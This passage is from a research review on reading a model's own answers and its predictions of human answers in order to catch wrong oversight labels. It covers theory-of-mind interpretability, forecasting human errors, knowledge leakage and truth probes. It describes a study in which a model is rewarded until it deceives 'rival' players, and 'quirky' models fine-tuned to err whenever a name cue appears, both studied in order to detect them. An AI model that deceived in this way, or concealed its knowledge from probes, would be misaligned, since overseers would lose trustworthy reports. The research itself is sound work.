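The best evidence for these steps is a wrong answer that the team produced by copying activations between two stories. They wrote a second story with new drinks and with the characters in the opposite order, so that its correct answer, "tea", was the first drink mentioned. They then copied the activations at the last position of this story into the same position of the original. Copying after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", because the model had already retrieved the word. Copying between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is correct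 in neither story. At that stage the activations held only a reference to the first drink, which was beer in the original story. Reciting a familiar ending would not explain this answer. The team restricted the experiments to 80 stories that the model answered correctly, so the results explain only its successes.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied where a model represents the difference between a belief and a fact, using items such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found one set of activations that holds a colour and another, at the position of the question, that selects whether the model answers with the believed colour or the real one. In models from three families, changing the stored colour affected answers about reality 89–95% as much as answers about Anna's belief. The stored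 colour therefore does not indicate whether it is true or merely believed.

A probe that finds "blue" in a model's internal state would not show whether the model treats blue as the truth or as Anna's opinion. This makes it harder to read the model's two answers from that state. Developers would have to probe the model at the point where it is answering a particular question, and know which question it is.

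### Heads that signal an outdated belief

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, went further by looking for components that represent when a belief no longer matches the world. In one of their stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives off. Bob then moves the truck to Juniper Lane. Alice would look for it on Elm Avenue, unless she had watched Bob move it.

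They swap the output of one attention head between two prompts. They run the model, mostly Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on a first prompt and record the head's output at the last position. Then they run a second prompt, replace the head's normal output with the recorded one, and let the rest of the computation continue. They measure how far this moves the logit margin, the difference between the model's raw output scores for the two possible answers. They do this separately for each of the model's 1,920 heads.

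What a swap reveals depends on how the two prompts differ. The team used three kinds of pair:

- **Same answer, different status.** In the first prompt the truck moves from Elm to Juniper and Alice misses it. In the second it moves from Juniper to Elm while she watches. She would go to Elm in both, so a head that carries the answer has nothing new to contribute. A head that carries "this belief is out of date" will push the second prompt towards Juniper, where the truck used to be.
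- **Different answer, same status.** Alice's belief is out of date in both prompts, or up to date in both, but the two streets change places. Here the swap moves the answer if the head carries the street.
- **Both different.**

The heads that signalled an outdated belief were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and the heads that fetched the answer were mostly in layers 36 to 46. Across all heads, the two patterns of effects were only weakly correlated (0.21), but their sum had a correlation of 0.98 with the effects for the third kind of pair, compared with 0.81 and 0.72 for the two patterns separately. In a second model, Gemma-2-27B, the sum's correlation was 0.99. So one group of heads registers whether the belief is out of date, another fetches the matching answer, and their effects roughly add up.

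The team then removed the mind from the task. In one set of prompts, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves, and the question is where the photograph shows it. In another, a short Python program makes a second list from a first one and then changes the first. If the second list is a true copy, it keeps the old value, and if it is only another name for the same list, it changes too. Much the same heads did the work in all three:

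| Tasks compared | Correlation for the "out of date" signal | Correlation for fetching the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and photographs | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Beliefs and Python | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Photographs and Python | 0.85 | 0.72 |

Similar patterns could still carry different signals, so Sahin and colleagues tested whether the signal from one task would work in another. They took 22 of the "out of date" heads and calculated how their average output differed between outdated and up-to-date cases. Adding this difference while the model read a belief story moved the logit margin towards the wrong answer by 20.9 more than a random change of the same size. The difference taken from photographs moved it by 23.2, and the one from Python by 15.6. Reversing the change reversed the effect, and shuffling the differences among the heads almost eliminated it. Transfer in other directions was weaker.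 On Python prompts, the belief and photograph signals had 36% and 39% of the effect of the Python signal.

The signal seems to work partly by directing the later heads to the old or the new location. When the team subtracted it just before those heads in stories where the character was mistaken, the heads' attention shifted towards the new location. The model still answered correctly for 94.2% of these stories, compared with 96.9% without the change and 94.7% with a random change. Adding the signal in stories where the character was right reduced accuracy more, from 92.9% to 64.4%, while a random change reduced it to 85.8%. The heads' attention was easier to change than the final answer, so the answer must also depend on something else.

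Sahin and colleagues conclude that these models solve the task with general-purpose parts, though they leave open whether other parts are specific to beliefs. A general mechanism has some appeal for oversight because it might also respond to other kinds of belief, such as one about the seasons. But the team tested only three simple story templates, and in each the belief was correct until something in the story changed. They also note that the signal they found may not be the one that separates true statements from false ones.

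### When the text does not supply the truth

In every one of these stories, the text states what is true. The model reads that Bob drove the truck to Juniper Lane and can compare that sentence with what Alice saw. When an overseer has to choose between distance and tilt as the cause of the seasons, nothing on the page settles the matter. The model must supply the truth from its own knowledge, and it must also work out what the overseer is likely to believe. The tests differ in how much of this they leave to the model:

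| Situation | Source of the belief | Source of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's cup is blue, she thinks, but really red | the text states it | the text states it |
| Sally, Noor or Alice misses a change | what the character saw | the text states it |
| A user states a false belief about a real fact | the text states it | the model's own knowledge |
| An overseer labels an item | the model's knowledge of people | the model's own knowledge |

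*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 models on statements of belief about real facts. If someone says "I believe that" and adds something false, the model should still acknowledge that the person believes it. The models were right 54.4% of the time when the false belief was the user's own and 80.7% of the time when it was a third person's.

The team later extended the work to 24 models. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release for the journal article, models from GPT-4o onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. When the belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that", their accuracy was only 1.6% lower for false beliefs than for true ones, compared with 15.5% lower for older models.

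The models probably knew the facts when they failed on questions about a user's belief, because they tended to correct the user instead of acknowledging the belief. The same habit would make predictions of human labels less accurate by pulling them towards the right answer. The models did better on third persons' beliefs, which suggests asking a model about "people" or "a typical rater" rather than the person it is talking to. But the prompt contains Mary's belief, so a model can score well by repeating it.

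In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked inside models in the same situation, using an AI system, also called Mechanist, that designs and runs its own experiments on other models. In their example, a model knows that the 2026 World Cup final is in New Jersey, then reads that James believes it is in Los Angeles. Some models then answer "Los Angeles" when asked where the final is, and others answer "New Jersey" when asked what James believes. The system found such failures in several model families, including GPT, Gemini and Claude.

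It then switched off attention heads in Pythia-1B, a very small model whose developers released copies saved throughout its training. Without one head in layer 4, accuracy on James's belief fell from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on the facts stayed at 71%. Without a few heads in later layers, accuracy on the facts fell from 78% to 21%, while accuracy on James's belief rose to 100%. The model therefore uses different parts to report a stated belief and to keep to a known fact that contradicts it. The ability to report the belief appeared earlier in training.

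This is closer to the overseer's case than the food truck is, because the fact came from the model's training. But the belief half of the task demands little. Without the heads that protect the fact, the model could name James's belief 100% of the time, and it only had to repeat what it had just read. An overseer's mistake is rarely written in the prompt, so the model would have to predict it.

Sahin and colleagues did not try their divergence signal on wrong labels, and no such test is known. The signal might not appear there, because Alice's belief was right until Bob moved the truck, whereas the distance explanation of the seasons was never right, and no event in the text made it wrong. A first test could use questions with known answers, including some questions that most people get wrong. Researchers would ask a model what most people would say, without stating either the popular answer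 or the true one, and check whether the 22 heads respond more strongly on the questions that people get wrong. Even if the signal passed this test, it would miss errors that the model shares with people.

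## Obtaining the model's prediction of what people will answer

To predict people's answers, developers can ask the model what share of people will choose each option, have it answer as if it were one of those people, or train it on real people's answers. All three methods can go wrong, and in most of the known errors the model overestimates how often people are right.

### Ways to get a prediction

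The simplest method is to ask the model a question such as "Of 100 people who label this item, how many will choose each option?" The reply directly gives a probability for each option. The model can also use everything it knows about the subject and the mistakes people commonly make in it, without pretending to know less. But a model can give precise percentages that have little basis, so developers have to check them against real answers.

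In role-play, developers describe a person, such as an adult who last studied science at school, and the model answers as that person. This suits tasks without fixed options because the simulated person can write an answer and explain it. But each run gives only one answer, so estimating what share of people would give each answer takes many runs with varied descriptions. The model must also avoid using knowledge the person would not have.

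Training the model on real answers from the overseers whose labels are in question fits its predictions to those people, much as the Maia networks learned to predict chess players' moves from their games. Wrong labels do no harm, since the aim is to predict what people mark, right or wrong. But this method needs many answers, and developers must test the model on items left out of training, or it may simply recall the labels. Training a separate copy of the model is also safer. In the experiments with linear equations, models that learned a single misconception became worse at solving the equations, so training the only copy could corrupt the model's own answers, which developers want to compare with its predictions.

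When a model is asked for the right answer, its probabilities for the options reflect its own uncertainty about the truth. Developers who used them as the predicted human answer would be comparing the model's own answer with itself. A smaller problem is that these probabilities only partly match people's choices. Liu and colleagues, who compared models' errors with students' answers, tested this for the wrong options on their 3,202 questions. When the model was given all four options and chose a letter, its probabilities had a correlation of 0.28 to 0.37 with the students' choices. The correlation was only 0.13 to 0.18 when the model was given just the question and the researchers calculated how likely it was to write each answer.

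Whichever method developers use, the question they ask the model should not include the right answer. For a doubtful label, nobody has a trusted answer to include anyway. The question should also cover all the options without calling any of them wrong, because the wording in the teacher study created an artificial link between prediction and knowledge.

### Scoring a forecast

Sadler and Sonnert's article for the AFT, the American teachers' union, gives the share of students who chose each answer to the question about the candle that has burned away. The table compares these shares with two invented forecasts. In forecast A, the misconception dominates, and in forecast B, most students know the answer.

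| What happened to the wax? | Students | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It turned into invisible gases (correct) | 17% | 25% | 60% |
| It is invisible and still in the air | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| It was completely destroyed | 8% | 10% | 5% |
| It melted and dripped to the bottom of the holder | 59% | 50% | 20% |
| It turned into energy | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A log score measures how much probability a forecast gave to what people actually chose. For each student, take the natural logarithm of the forecast probability for that student's choice, then average over all the students. If *p* is the share of students who chose an option and *q* is the forecast for it, the score is the sum of *p* × ln *q* over the options. Scores are negative, and those closer to zero are better. For forecast A the sum is:

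0.17 ln 0.25 + 0.06 ln 0.05 + 0.08 ln 0.10 + 0.59 ln 0.50 + 0.10 ln 0.10 = −1.24

Forecast B scores −1.69. That is worse than a forecast made with no information, which would give every option 20% and score −1.61. Most of forecast B's loss comes from giving only a 20% chance to the dripping wax, which 59% of students chose. The best possible score is −1.21, which a forecast gets by matching the students' shares exactly.

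The score also penalizes overconfidence. A forecast of 95% for the dripping wax, 2% for the gases and 1% for each other option identifies the most popular answer but scores −1.80, because two students in five chose something else. A forecast scores minus infinity if it gives 0% to an option that somebody chooses, so developers should set a small minimum probability for every option.

The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so it also works on items whose correct answer nobody knows. If developers have only one label per item, they can take the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that label and average these logarithms over many items.

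### Items that people get wrong

An average over all items can look good even if the model never predicts a mistake. The research note *Can we reproduce specific human error modes with LM user simulators?* gives an example from a memory test in which 53 people typed back short strings of digits. Its test set contains 517 digit positions, and people typed something other than the right digit, or stopped early, at 52 of them. The note compares several ways of predicting what they typed:

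| Method | Correct at all 517 positions | Correct at the 52 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict the right digit | 89.9% | 0% |
| Decision trees | 90.3% | 13.5% |
| Language model with limited memory | 82.4% | 7.7% |
| Random digits | 7.5% | 5.8% |

The decision-tree model was trained on 473 other trials rather than on language, using features such as the length of the string and the position within it. The language model, Qwen3-Next-80B, had not been trained on these people's answers. Its memory was limited to four slots, a design other researchers had developed to make models forget at a human rate. It made roughly as many mistakes as people, but seldom the same ones. Where people made errors, the trees correctly predicted their answers at seven positions, the language model at four and the random digits at three, too few to rank the methods with confidence. Memory lapses are also mostly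 slips, which are hard to predict. Misconceptions should be easier to predict because many people share them.

Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational ASSIST*, tested predictions of schoolwork on a much larger scale. For each of 500 students, they gave four models the student's earlier answers to maths problems and asked for the exact answer the student would give next. Each model made about 27,000 predictions.

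| Model | All answers | Student marked right | Student's answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44.3% | 72.6% | 3.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.2% | 62.9% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-80B-Thinking | 38.5% | 57.6% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3-80B-Instruct | 35.5% | 50.3% | 13.5% |

The models' ranking on wrong answers is the exact reverse of their overall ranking. Llama came first overall because it usually predicted the correct answer, which was in the prompt. Anyone who chose a model by its overall score would have picked the one that was worst at predicting mistakes. The models also predicted whether a student would be right about as badly from 400 earlier answers as from 50.

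The last column probably understates how well the models could predict mistakes, because they had to name a single answer. Suppose a student has a 60% chance of being right and a 30% chance of making one particular mistake. The best single guess is the right answer, and that guess fails every time the student makes the mistake. A forecast of the share of people giving each answer would get credit for assigning 30% to the mistake. The fairest report would therefore give the average log score separately for items whose most popular answer is right and items whose most popular answer is wrong. Developers need questions with known answers to separate the items this way, but they can then use the tested model on items without known answers.

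### How many people err, and which mistake they make

To forecast what share of people will choose each option, a model must accurately predict both how many will miss the correct answer and which wrong options they will choose. Researchers have mostly tested these predictions separately.

Worden and colleagues tested how well four models predict which wrong options students choose, using 236 multiple-choice questions and giving the models the correct answers. The best model, the ordinary version of Qwen, picked the students' most common wrong option 47.9% of the time, against 35.8% for random guessing. The version of Qwen that reasons at length scored 40.2%, and GPT-OSS-120B did no better than chance. Three of the four models did worse than chance at picking the least common wrong option. The models seem able to identify some well-known mistakes but poor at predicting how tempting the others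 are.

Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make Mistakes*, made the task easier by describing the misconception. They used a set of 1,857 school maths questions in which experts had written the wrong options and linked many of them to particular misunderstandings. One example of such a misunderstanding is the belief that the range of a list of numbers is its largest number. Given a description like this, the model had to choose the option that a student with that belief would choose. The researchers also had the models solve the questions normally:

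| Model | Solved the question | Simulated the misconception |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.4% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 85.0% | 64.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 74.1% | 40.6% |

Even GPT-4.1 missed a third of the answers after reading what the student believed. A model predicting an overseer's label would also have to guess the belief, so it would probably do worse. But experts chose which wrong answer counted as right, and some descriptions may fit more than one option, so the score may understate how well GPT-4.1 predicts mistakes.

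Ross and Andreas also trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to simulate human mistakes more accurately without showing it any human errors. In their method, MISTAKE, a model invents a wrong answer, guesses the misconception behind it and then answers the question again as a student with that misconception. The method checks whether this leads to the same wrong answer and, if so, gives the example more weight in training. Accuracy at simulating misconceptions rose only from 40.8% to 44.4%. The check helped more with inventing wrong answers. For GPT-4o, with no training, keeping only the answers that passed raised the share that matched an expert's wrong option from 42.7% to 49.7%. Developers could use such a check on items without fixed options, where the model must first list the mistakes people might make.

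Predicting how many people will err is also difficult. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave 21 models questions and correct answers from the American medical licensing exam, Cambridge English reading tests and the two parts of the SAT, a college admission test. They asked the models how hard each question would be and compared the replies with data from real students. The average rank correlation was 0.28, where 1 means a model put the questions in exactly the right order. The average for each set of questions ranged from 0.13 for medicine to 0.41 for SAT maths. More capable models were not reliably better, since GPT-5 averaged 0.34 and the older GPT-4.1 averaged 0.44.

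The advanced models tended to underestimate how hard the questions were. The models also agreed with one another more than with the students, so a second model's forecast is not an independent check on the first. Combining the best models' estimates raised the correlation for SAT maths from 0.56 to 0.66, but on the medical questions, adding weaker models immediately made the result worse.

### Knowledge that leaks into the prediction

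Li and colleagues explain part of this failure by the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when judging what others will find hard. Of the third of medical questions that were hardest for students, 70% were solved by over 90% of the models. The researchers then told the models to answer as weak, average or strong students. Accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point, and not always in the intended direction. When GPT-4o played a weak student, its score on the medical questions rose from 95.2% to 96.0%.

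Such role-play would predict an overseer's mistakes poorly, because a simulated novice who gets 96% of medical questions right makes almost none. But averaging a model's difficulty estimates over the different roles raised the average correlation from 0.28 to 0.35, and from 0.34 to 0.47 for GPT-5. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to random variation cancelling out rather than to better role-play. Developers who ask for shares could get some of the same benefit by repeating the question with different descriptions of the raters and averaging the replies. Showing the models examples of real students' mistakes might have helped more, but the study did not try this.

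A model's own knowledge can also affect its simulation of someone who lacks it, even when the simulated person denies having it. This is called knowledge leakage, and it is hard to detect in opinions and ratings because they have no correct answer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, got round this by pairing real but obscure items with invented ones. For psyllium husk, a food supplement, they made up "Psyllyer humb", and they discarded any invented name that one of the models claimed to recognise. They then prompted each model to play a person who knew little about the field and had never heard of the item, and to rate both names on a seven-point scale. A person who knew neither should rate them about the same.

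When the researchers directly asked the simulated person about real items, in 96 questions to each of two models, it never claimed to know one. But in ratings from five recent OpenAI and Google models, real items with a good record scored 0.32 points higher than their invented twins, and 72 of the 88 items scored higher. Asking a model whether it has set its knowledge aside therefore does not test whether it has.

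The average difference between 90 real items with a bad record and their twins was close to zero, but it combined two opposite effects. Household chemicals and food additives scored 0.36 points below their twins on questions that concerned the documented hazard fairly directly, such as how safe a product was to use at home. Companies and civic organisations scored 0.44 points above their twins on less direct questions, such as how likely the person was to buy from the company. Lee and colleagues suggest that both the facts about an item and the mere familiarity of a real name leak into the scores. They noticed the split only after seeing the results, and the kind of item changed along with the kind of question, so the experiment can't establish the cause.

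These effects are modest compared with the gap between good and bad items, which a simulated expert rated at least 2.8 points apart. The study also had no human participants, and part of the difference may come from how the names sound. An invented name can seem odd to someone who has never heard of the real one. The drop for hazardous chemicals is harder to explain this way, because a familiar-sounding name should raise a rating if it has any effect.

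Leakage of a model's own knowledge into its predictions of people's answers can help developers find wrong labels, because it is evidence of what the model knows. For example, if a model keeps overestimating how many people will choose tilt as the cause of the seasons, it probably regards tilt as correct. But developers can notice the overestimate only if they know what people actually chose, and asking the model for its own answer is a more direct way to learn what it regards as correct.

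Leakage is harmful because it moves the prediction towards the model's own answer, which shrinks the gap that is supposed to reveal the wrong label. Suppose 30% of people would mark tilt, and the model's own answer gives tilt a probability of 95%. An accurate prediction leaves a gap of 65 percentage points. If the prediction is instead a weighted average, with 70% of the weight on the accurate forecast and 30% on the model's own answer, it gives tilt 49.5%, and the gap falls to 45.5 points.

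Leakage seems to vary between items. In the ratings of items with a good record, the difference ranged from 0.05 points for civic organisations to 0.51 for brands and food additives. This variation can change which items have the largest gaps. Equal leakage would do limited damage, because it would shrink every gap in the same proportion and leave the ranking unchanged. Leakage may well be greatest where the model is most confident about the facts, which is also where its disagreement with a label would be most useful. Developers can estimate the effect from a sample of items that many people have answered. If the model consistently predicts too many correct answers on some kind of question, they can adjust its predictions for that kind.

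### Simulated students who drop their mistakes

A model that has begun to play someone with a misconception may not stay in that role. A student who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one in each column will calculate 182 − 125 as 63 instead of 57. The student may see the error if a teacher explains borrowing, but a remark about an unrelated mistake should help less.

Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested seven models on this difference. Each model played a student who had given a particular wrong answer, and then received an explanation that addressed the student's misconception, an explanation that addressed a different one, or a bare statement that the answer was wrong. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-OSS-120B switched to the correct answer 96% of the time after the relevant explanation, 94% after the irrelevant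 one and 93% after the bare statement. For the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 73%, 68% and 59%.

Do and colleagues summarise this as a selectivity score, which is the rate after relevant feedback minus the average of the other two rates. The five Qwen and GPT-OSS models scored between 0 and 0.02, and the two Llama models between 0.08 and 0.14. The models that were best at finding the right answer without guidance were the least selective, which suggests that any correction led them to stop playing the student and solve the problem. In a further test, where the models first explained the wrong answer in the student's voice, several stronger ones gave a coherent explanation that fitted the misconception but abandoned it after any feedback. A convincing explanation of a mistake is therefore weak evidence that the model will keep simulating it.

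The prompt contained the student's wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, so the model had to infer which misconception to maintain. The test also lacked a comparison with real students, some of whom would find the right answer after hearing only that they were wrong. But a real class would be very unlikely to do so 93% of the time.

Do and colleagues made two small models more selective by fine-tuning them on examples in which the student changes their mind only in response to relevant feedback. The selectivity score rose by 0.56 for Qwen3-4B on the arithmetic problems, but by only 0.09 for Llama-3.1-8B on a second set with more finely divided misconceptions. Another model wrote the examples to the researchers' specification, so the two models were trained on a theory of how students behave rather than on records of real students.

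Predicting a label requires only one answer and no teacher, so this failure need not occur. But the prompt can accidentally include a correction, such as a remark that many people get the question wrong or a follow-up asking whether the simulated person is sure. Developers should leave these out and keep the first answer. The problem is harder to avoid when overseers read an AI-written critique before they label an item. A model simulating those overseers would probably overestimate how many the critique would persuade, and so fail to predict the wrong labels they would still give after reading it.

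### Mistakes that stronger models share with people

As models improve, a growing share of the mistakes they still make may be ones people make too. This could offset some of the usefulness these predictions gain from the models being right more often. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) studied this with logic puzzles in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*. In one example of the kind of reasoning they had in mind, people are told that either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. They are also told that Sally has a king. About 60% of people think it follows that Mary has an ace, but Sally could have a king while John has a queen and someone else has a jack.

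According to one psychological theory, people make this mistake because they treat the king as a clue to the first possibility and drop the second too soon. Richardson and colleagues used software based on it to generate 383 puzzles for which the theory predicts a specific wrong conclusion. They gave the puzzles to 38 models and compared the results with each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers. The share of a model's wrong answers that matched the predicted fallacy tended to rise with its rating (rank correlation 0.36).

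Only the make-up of the errors changed with a model's rating. The rating had no relation to how many puzzles a model solved, and no clear relation to how many fallacies it committed in total. The cause is unknown, but Richardson and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have trained on more faulty human reasoning, or that training on human feedback may make models reason alike. They judged errors against the theory and did not give these 383 puzzles to people. The strongest models they tested, such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025. Liu and colleagues found a similar trend with real students' answers, but in models of the same period or older.

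If the trend continues, a larger proportion of a strong model's errors will be ones people also make, which leave no gap between the model's answer and theirs. The number of these shared errors could still fall if stronger models make fewer errors overall. In an invented example, a weak model is wrong on 40% of items and half of its errors match the popular mistake, so it shares people's mistake on 20% of items. A stronger model is wrong on 10% of items and 80% of its errors match, so it shares people's mistake on only 8%. On the logic puzzles, stronger models solved no more than weaker ones, so there was no drop in total errors to offset the trend.

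Reversing the order of a puzzle's statements exposed some of these errors. The order makes no logical difference, but it often affects people's conclusions. With the order reversed, GPT-4.5 correctly answered 68% of the puzzles on which it had committed the fallacy, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly answered 50% of those it had gotten wrong in the same way. Developers could ask for the model's own answer with the statements in more than one order and treat a changed answer as a sign of possible error, even where the first answer agrees with the label.

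## Reading the model's own answer

The comparison needs the model's own answer as well as a prediction of what people will say. Developers can ask the model for its answer, look at the scores behind its reply, or train a probe on its activations. Each successive method needs more access and more work, and makes it harder to be sure what is being measured.

### A neutral question and the scores behind the reply

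The simplest method is to ask the model which answer is true. The prompt should leave out the label, the overseer's opinion and what most people think. It should also be separate from any prompt in which the model has played an overseer. Even then, the reply may not match what the model has worked out.

In an extreme example, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026, *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*) tested Qwen3-0.6B, a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, on 1,200 logic problems. Each problem gave premises and a conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed, YES or NO. Half of the conclusions followed. The others differed from a valid conclusion by a single edit, such as an added "not" or two swapped nouns. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%.

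The logit margin, here the score for YES minus the score for NO, was more informative. The model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero. The margin was above zero in all 1,200 cases, but it tended to be higher for valid conclusions. Its AUROC was 0.887, so it ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one about 89% of the time.

The team then replaced zero with a threshold of about 2.93. They chose it using 29 of the 30 types of argument in the data, tested it on the remaining type, and repeated this for each type. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked just as well, but only because the team knew that half the conclusions were valid. Developers checking labels don't know what share of the answers is right, so they would have to set the threshold using similar questions with known answers. They would also have to reset it for each prompt, because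 accuracy ranged from 63% to 83% when the team applied a threshold from one phrasing of the question to another.

Showing the model four worked examples had nearly the same effect as moving the threshold. It shifted the margins until about half were below zero, mostly kept their ranking, and brought accuracy to 81.4%. Letting the model reason at length before answering brought accuracy to 90.2%, so the reasoning probably improved the judgment itself. When a model can reason this way, its answer to a neutral question after reasoning is therefore a sensible first reading.

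Larger models had other problems. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 94.3% when it had to choose YES or NO, but only 84.8% when it could reply freely, partly because 113 of its free replies contained neither word. Arbitrary labels caused a worse failure. When the 4-billion-parameter version had to answer "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it did not, its margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with one order of the options. The margin ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards, so changing the threshold could not fix it. Developers can avoid this failure by using plain words as answers, and can detect it by testing the margin on items whose answers are known.

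### A probe trained on labels

A supervised probe skips the output and reads the activations. The usual kind is a logistic probe, which calculates

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *h* is the list of activations at one layer and one position in the text, *w* is a list with one weight for each activation, and *b* is a constant. σ turns the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for statements labelled true and close to 0 for statements labelled false.

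The probe learns what "true" means only from those labels. If the overseers provided them, the probe may learn to detect what people believe, because systematic errors in the labels favour such a probe just as they favour the human simulator in the vault example.

Throwing out the doubtful items doesn't solve this, because if the developers keep only items that people get right, the two probes fit equally well and the labels can't determine which one training produces. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this complete agreement between two possible labels "perfect aliasing" and studies it in a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret number, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true number and tell a rival the other one. With allies, the true number and the number the model should report are always the same.

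Jayabahu rewarded a Gemma-2-9B model for playing this way until it deceived rivals on every trial. A final-layer probe trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals, ranking the trials almost perfectly backwards, as a probe for the reported number would. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation, with the true number as the label, scored 1.000, so the true number was still readable. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. The prompt also contained the number, so the probe may just have found a copy of it.

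Despite aliasing, a probe can still follow the truth. Two other models in the study learned to give rivals the same answer every time, whatever the secret number was. Probes trained only on conversations with allies still followed the truth in conversations with rivals, with scores of 0.815 and 0.969. In one of those models, separate probes could read both the true number and the letter that the rules required as the answer, which suggests that a model can hold the two at once. But the outcome is hard to predict. In another test, two probes were both perfect on new conversations with allies, yet one scored 0.986 and the other 0.080 on the same conversations with rivals. Likewise, a probe's success on items that people get right doesn't show whether it will follow the truth or people's belief on items they get wrong.

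The remedy is to train the probe on some items where belief and truth differ, with the truth as the label. For example, the distance explanation of the seasons would be labeled false and the tilt explanation true. The training set also needs popular beliefs that are correct, or the probe could learn to reject anything that sounds like a common opinion. Well-known misconceptions can supply the items where belief and truth differ, but developers most want to find mistakes nobody has noticed. No study seems to have tested whether a probe trained on well-known misconceptions also works on unnoticed mistakes.

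### Models trained to err on cue

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* provides the best evidence that a probe can stay accurate when a model's answers are wrong. The researchers fine-tuned eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of two-option questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model gives the right answer when the name Alice appears in the prompt, but follows a faulty rule when the name Bob appears. For example, with Bob in the prompt, models trained on addition accept a sum whose first digit is one too high, and models trained on geography treat the largest city in a region as its capital.

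The researchers trained probes on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. They measured how much of the gap between unreliable and reliable readings each probe closed:

share recovered = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's answers, which averaged 0.53. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts, which averaged 0.89. The best method, a logistic probe that used the activations for both possible answers, recovered 89% of the gap, for an AUROC of about 0.85. In a harder test, the researchers trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's, and the same method recovered 75% of the gap.

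This training set was aliased too, because with Alice the right answer is also the model's output. Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the right answer, while those on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output. The quirky-model study therefore recommends using the earliest layer at which a probe scores close to its best on the kind of question it was trained on. Jayabahu likewise found that the probes that failed at the final layer had been perfect at some earlier layers.

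Results on two of the question sets limit how far the 89% applies to human mistakes. Bob's belief about capitals is the sort of mistake people really make, but on that set the floor and ceiling in the harder test were 0.89 and 0.93, too close for the share recovered to mean much. On the science questions, which are closest to what overseers might label, the best method recovered 77% of the gap in the ordinary test and only 40% in the harder one. The models had also learned their mistakes in a late round of training, where a name signaled when to make them. A misconception that a model absorbed from ordinary text has no such signal, and the model may have no separate record of the right answer.

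### Searching without labels

If human labels might teach a probe human beliefs, one response is to use no labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method called contrast-consistent search, or CCS. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The method has three steps:

1. Write each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" (*x*⁺) and once with "No" (*x*⁻).
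2. Record the activations for each version. From these, subtract the average for all the "Yes" texts or all the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply read the last word.
3. Train a logistic probe to make the sum of two penalties as small as possible:

consistency = [*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]²

confidence = min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

The consistency penalty is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could get a zero penalty by always giving 0.5, so the confidence penalty pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero. The final answer is the average of *p*(*x*⁺) and 1 − *p*(*x*⁻).

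On average over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own outputs were right 67.2% of the time after a threshold correction like the one described above, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This lowered the accuracy of one model's outputs from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed above 82%. Most of the other models' outputs were hardly affected, so the experiment was a meaningful test of CCS's resistance to misleading prompts on only one model.

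The two penalties don't mention truth, and a popular belief can satisfy them just as well. Take the question "Does distance from the Sun cause the seasons?" and three invented probes:

| What the probe reads | *p*(*x*⁺) | *p*(*x*⁻) | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Popular belief | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

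The method rejects the third probe but gives no basis for choosing between the first and second. For the same reason, it can't distinguish a probe for "true" from a probe for "false". Burns and colleagues chose whichever direction was more accurate on the test questions, so in practice they used a little information about the right answers.

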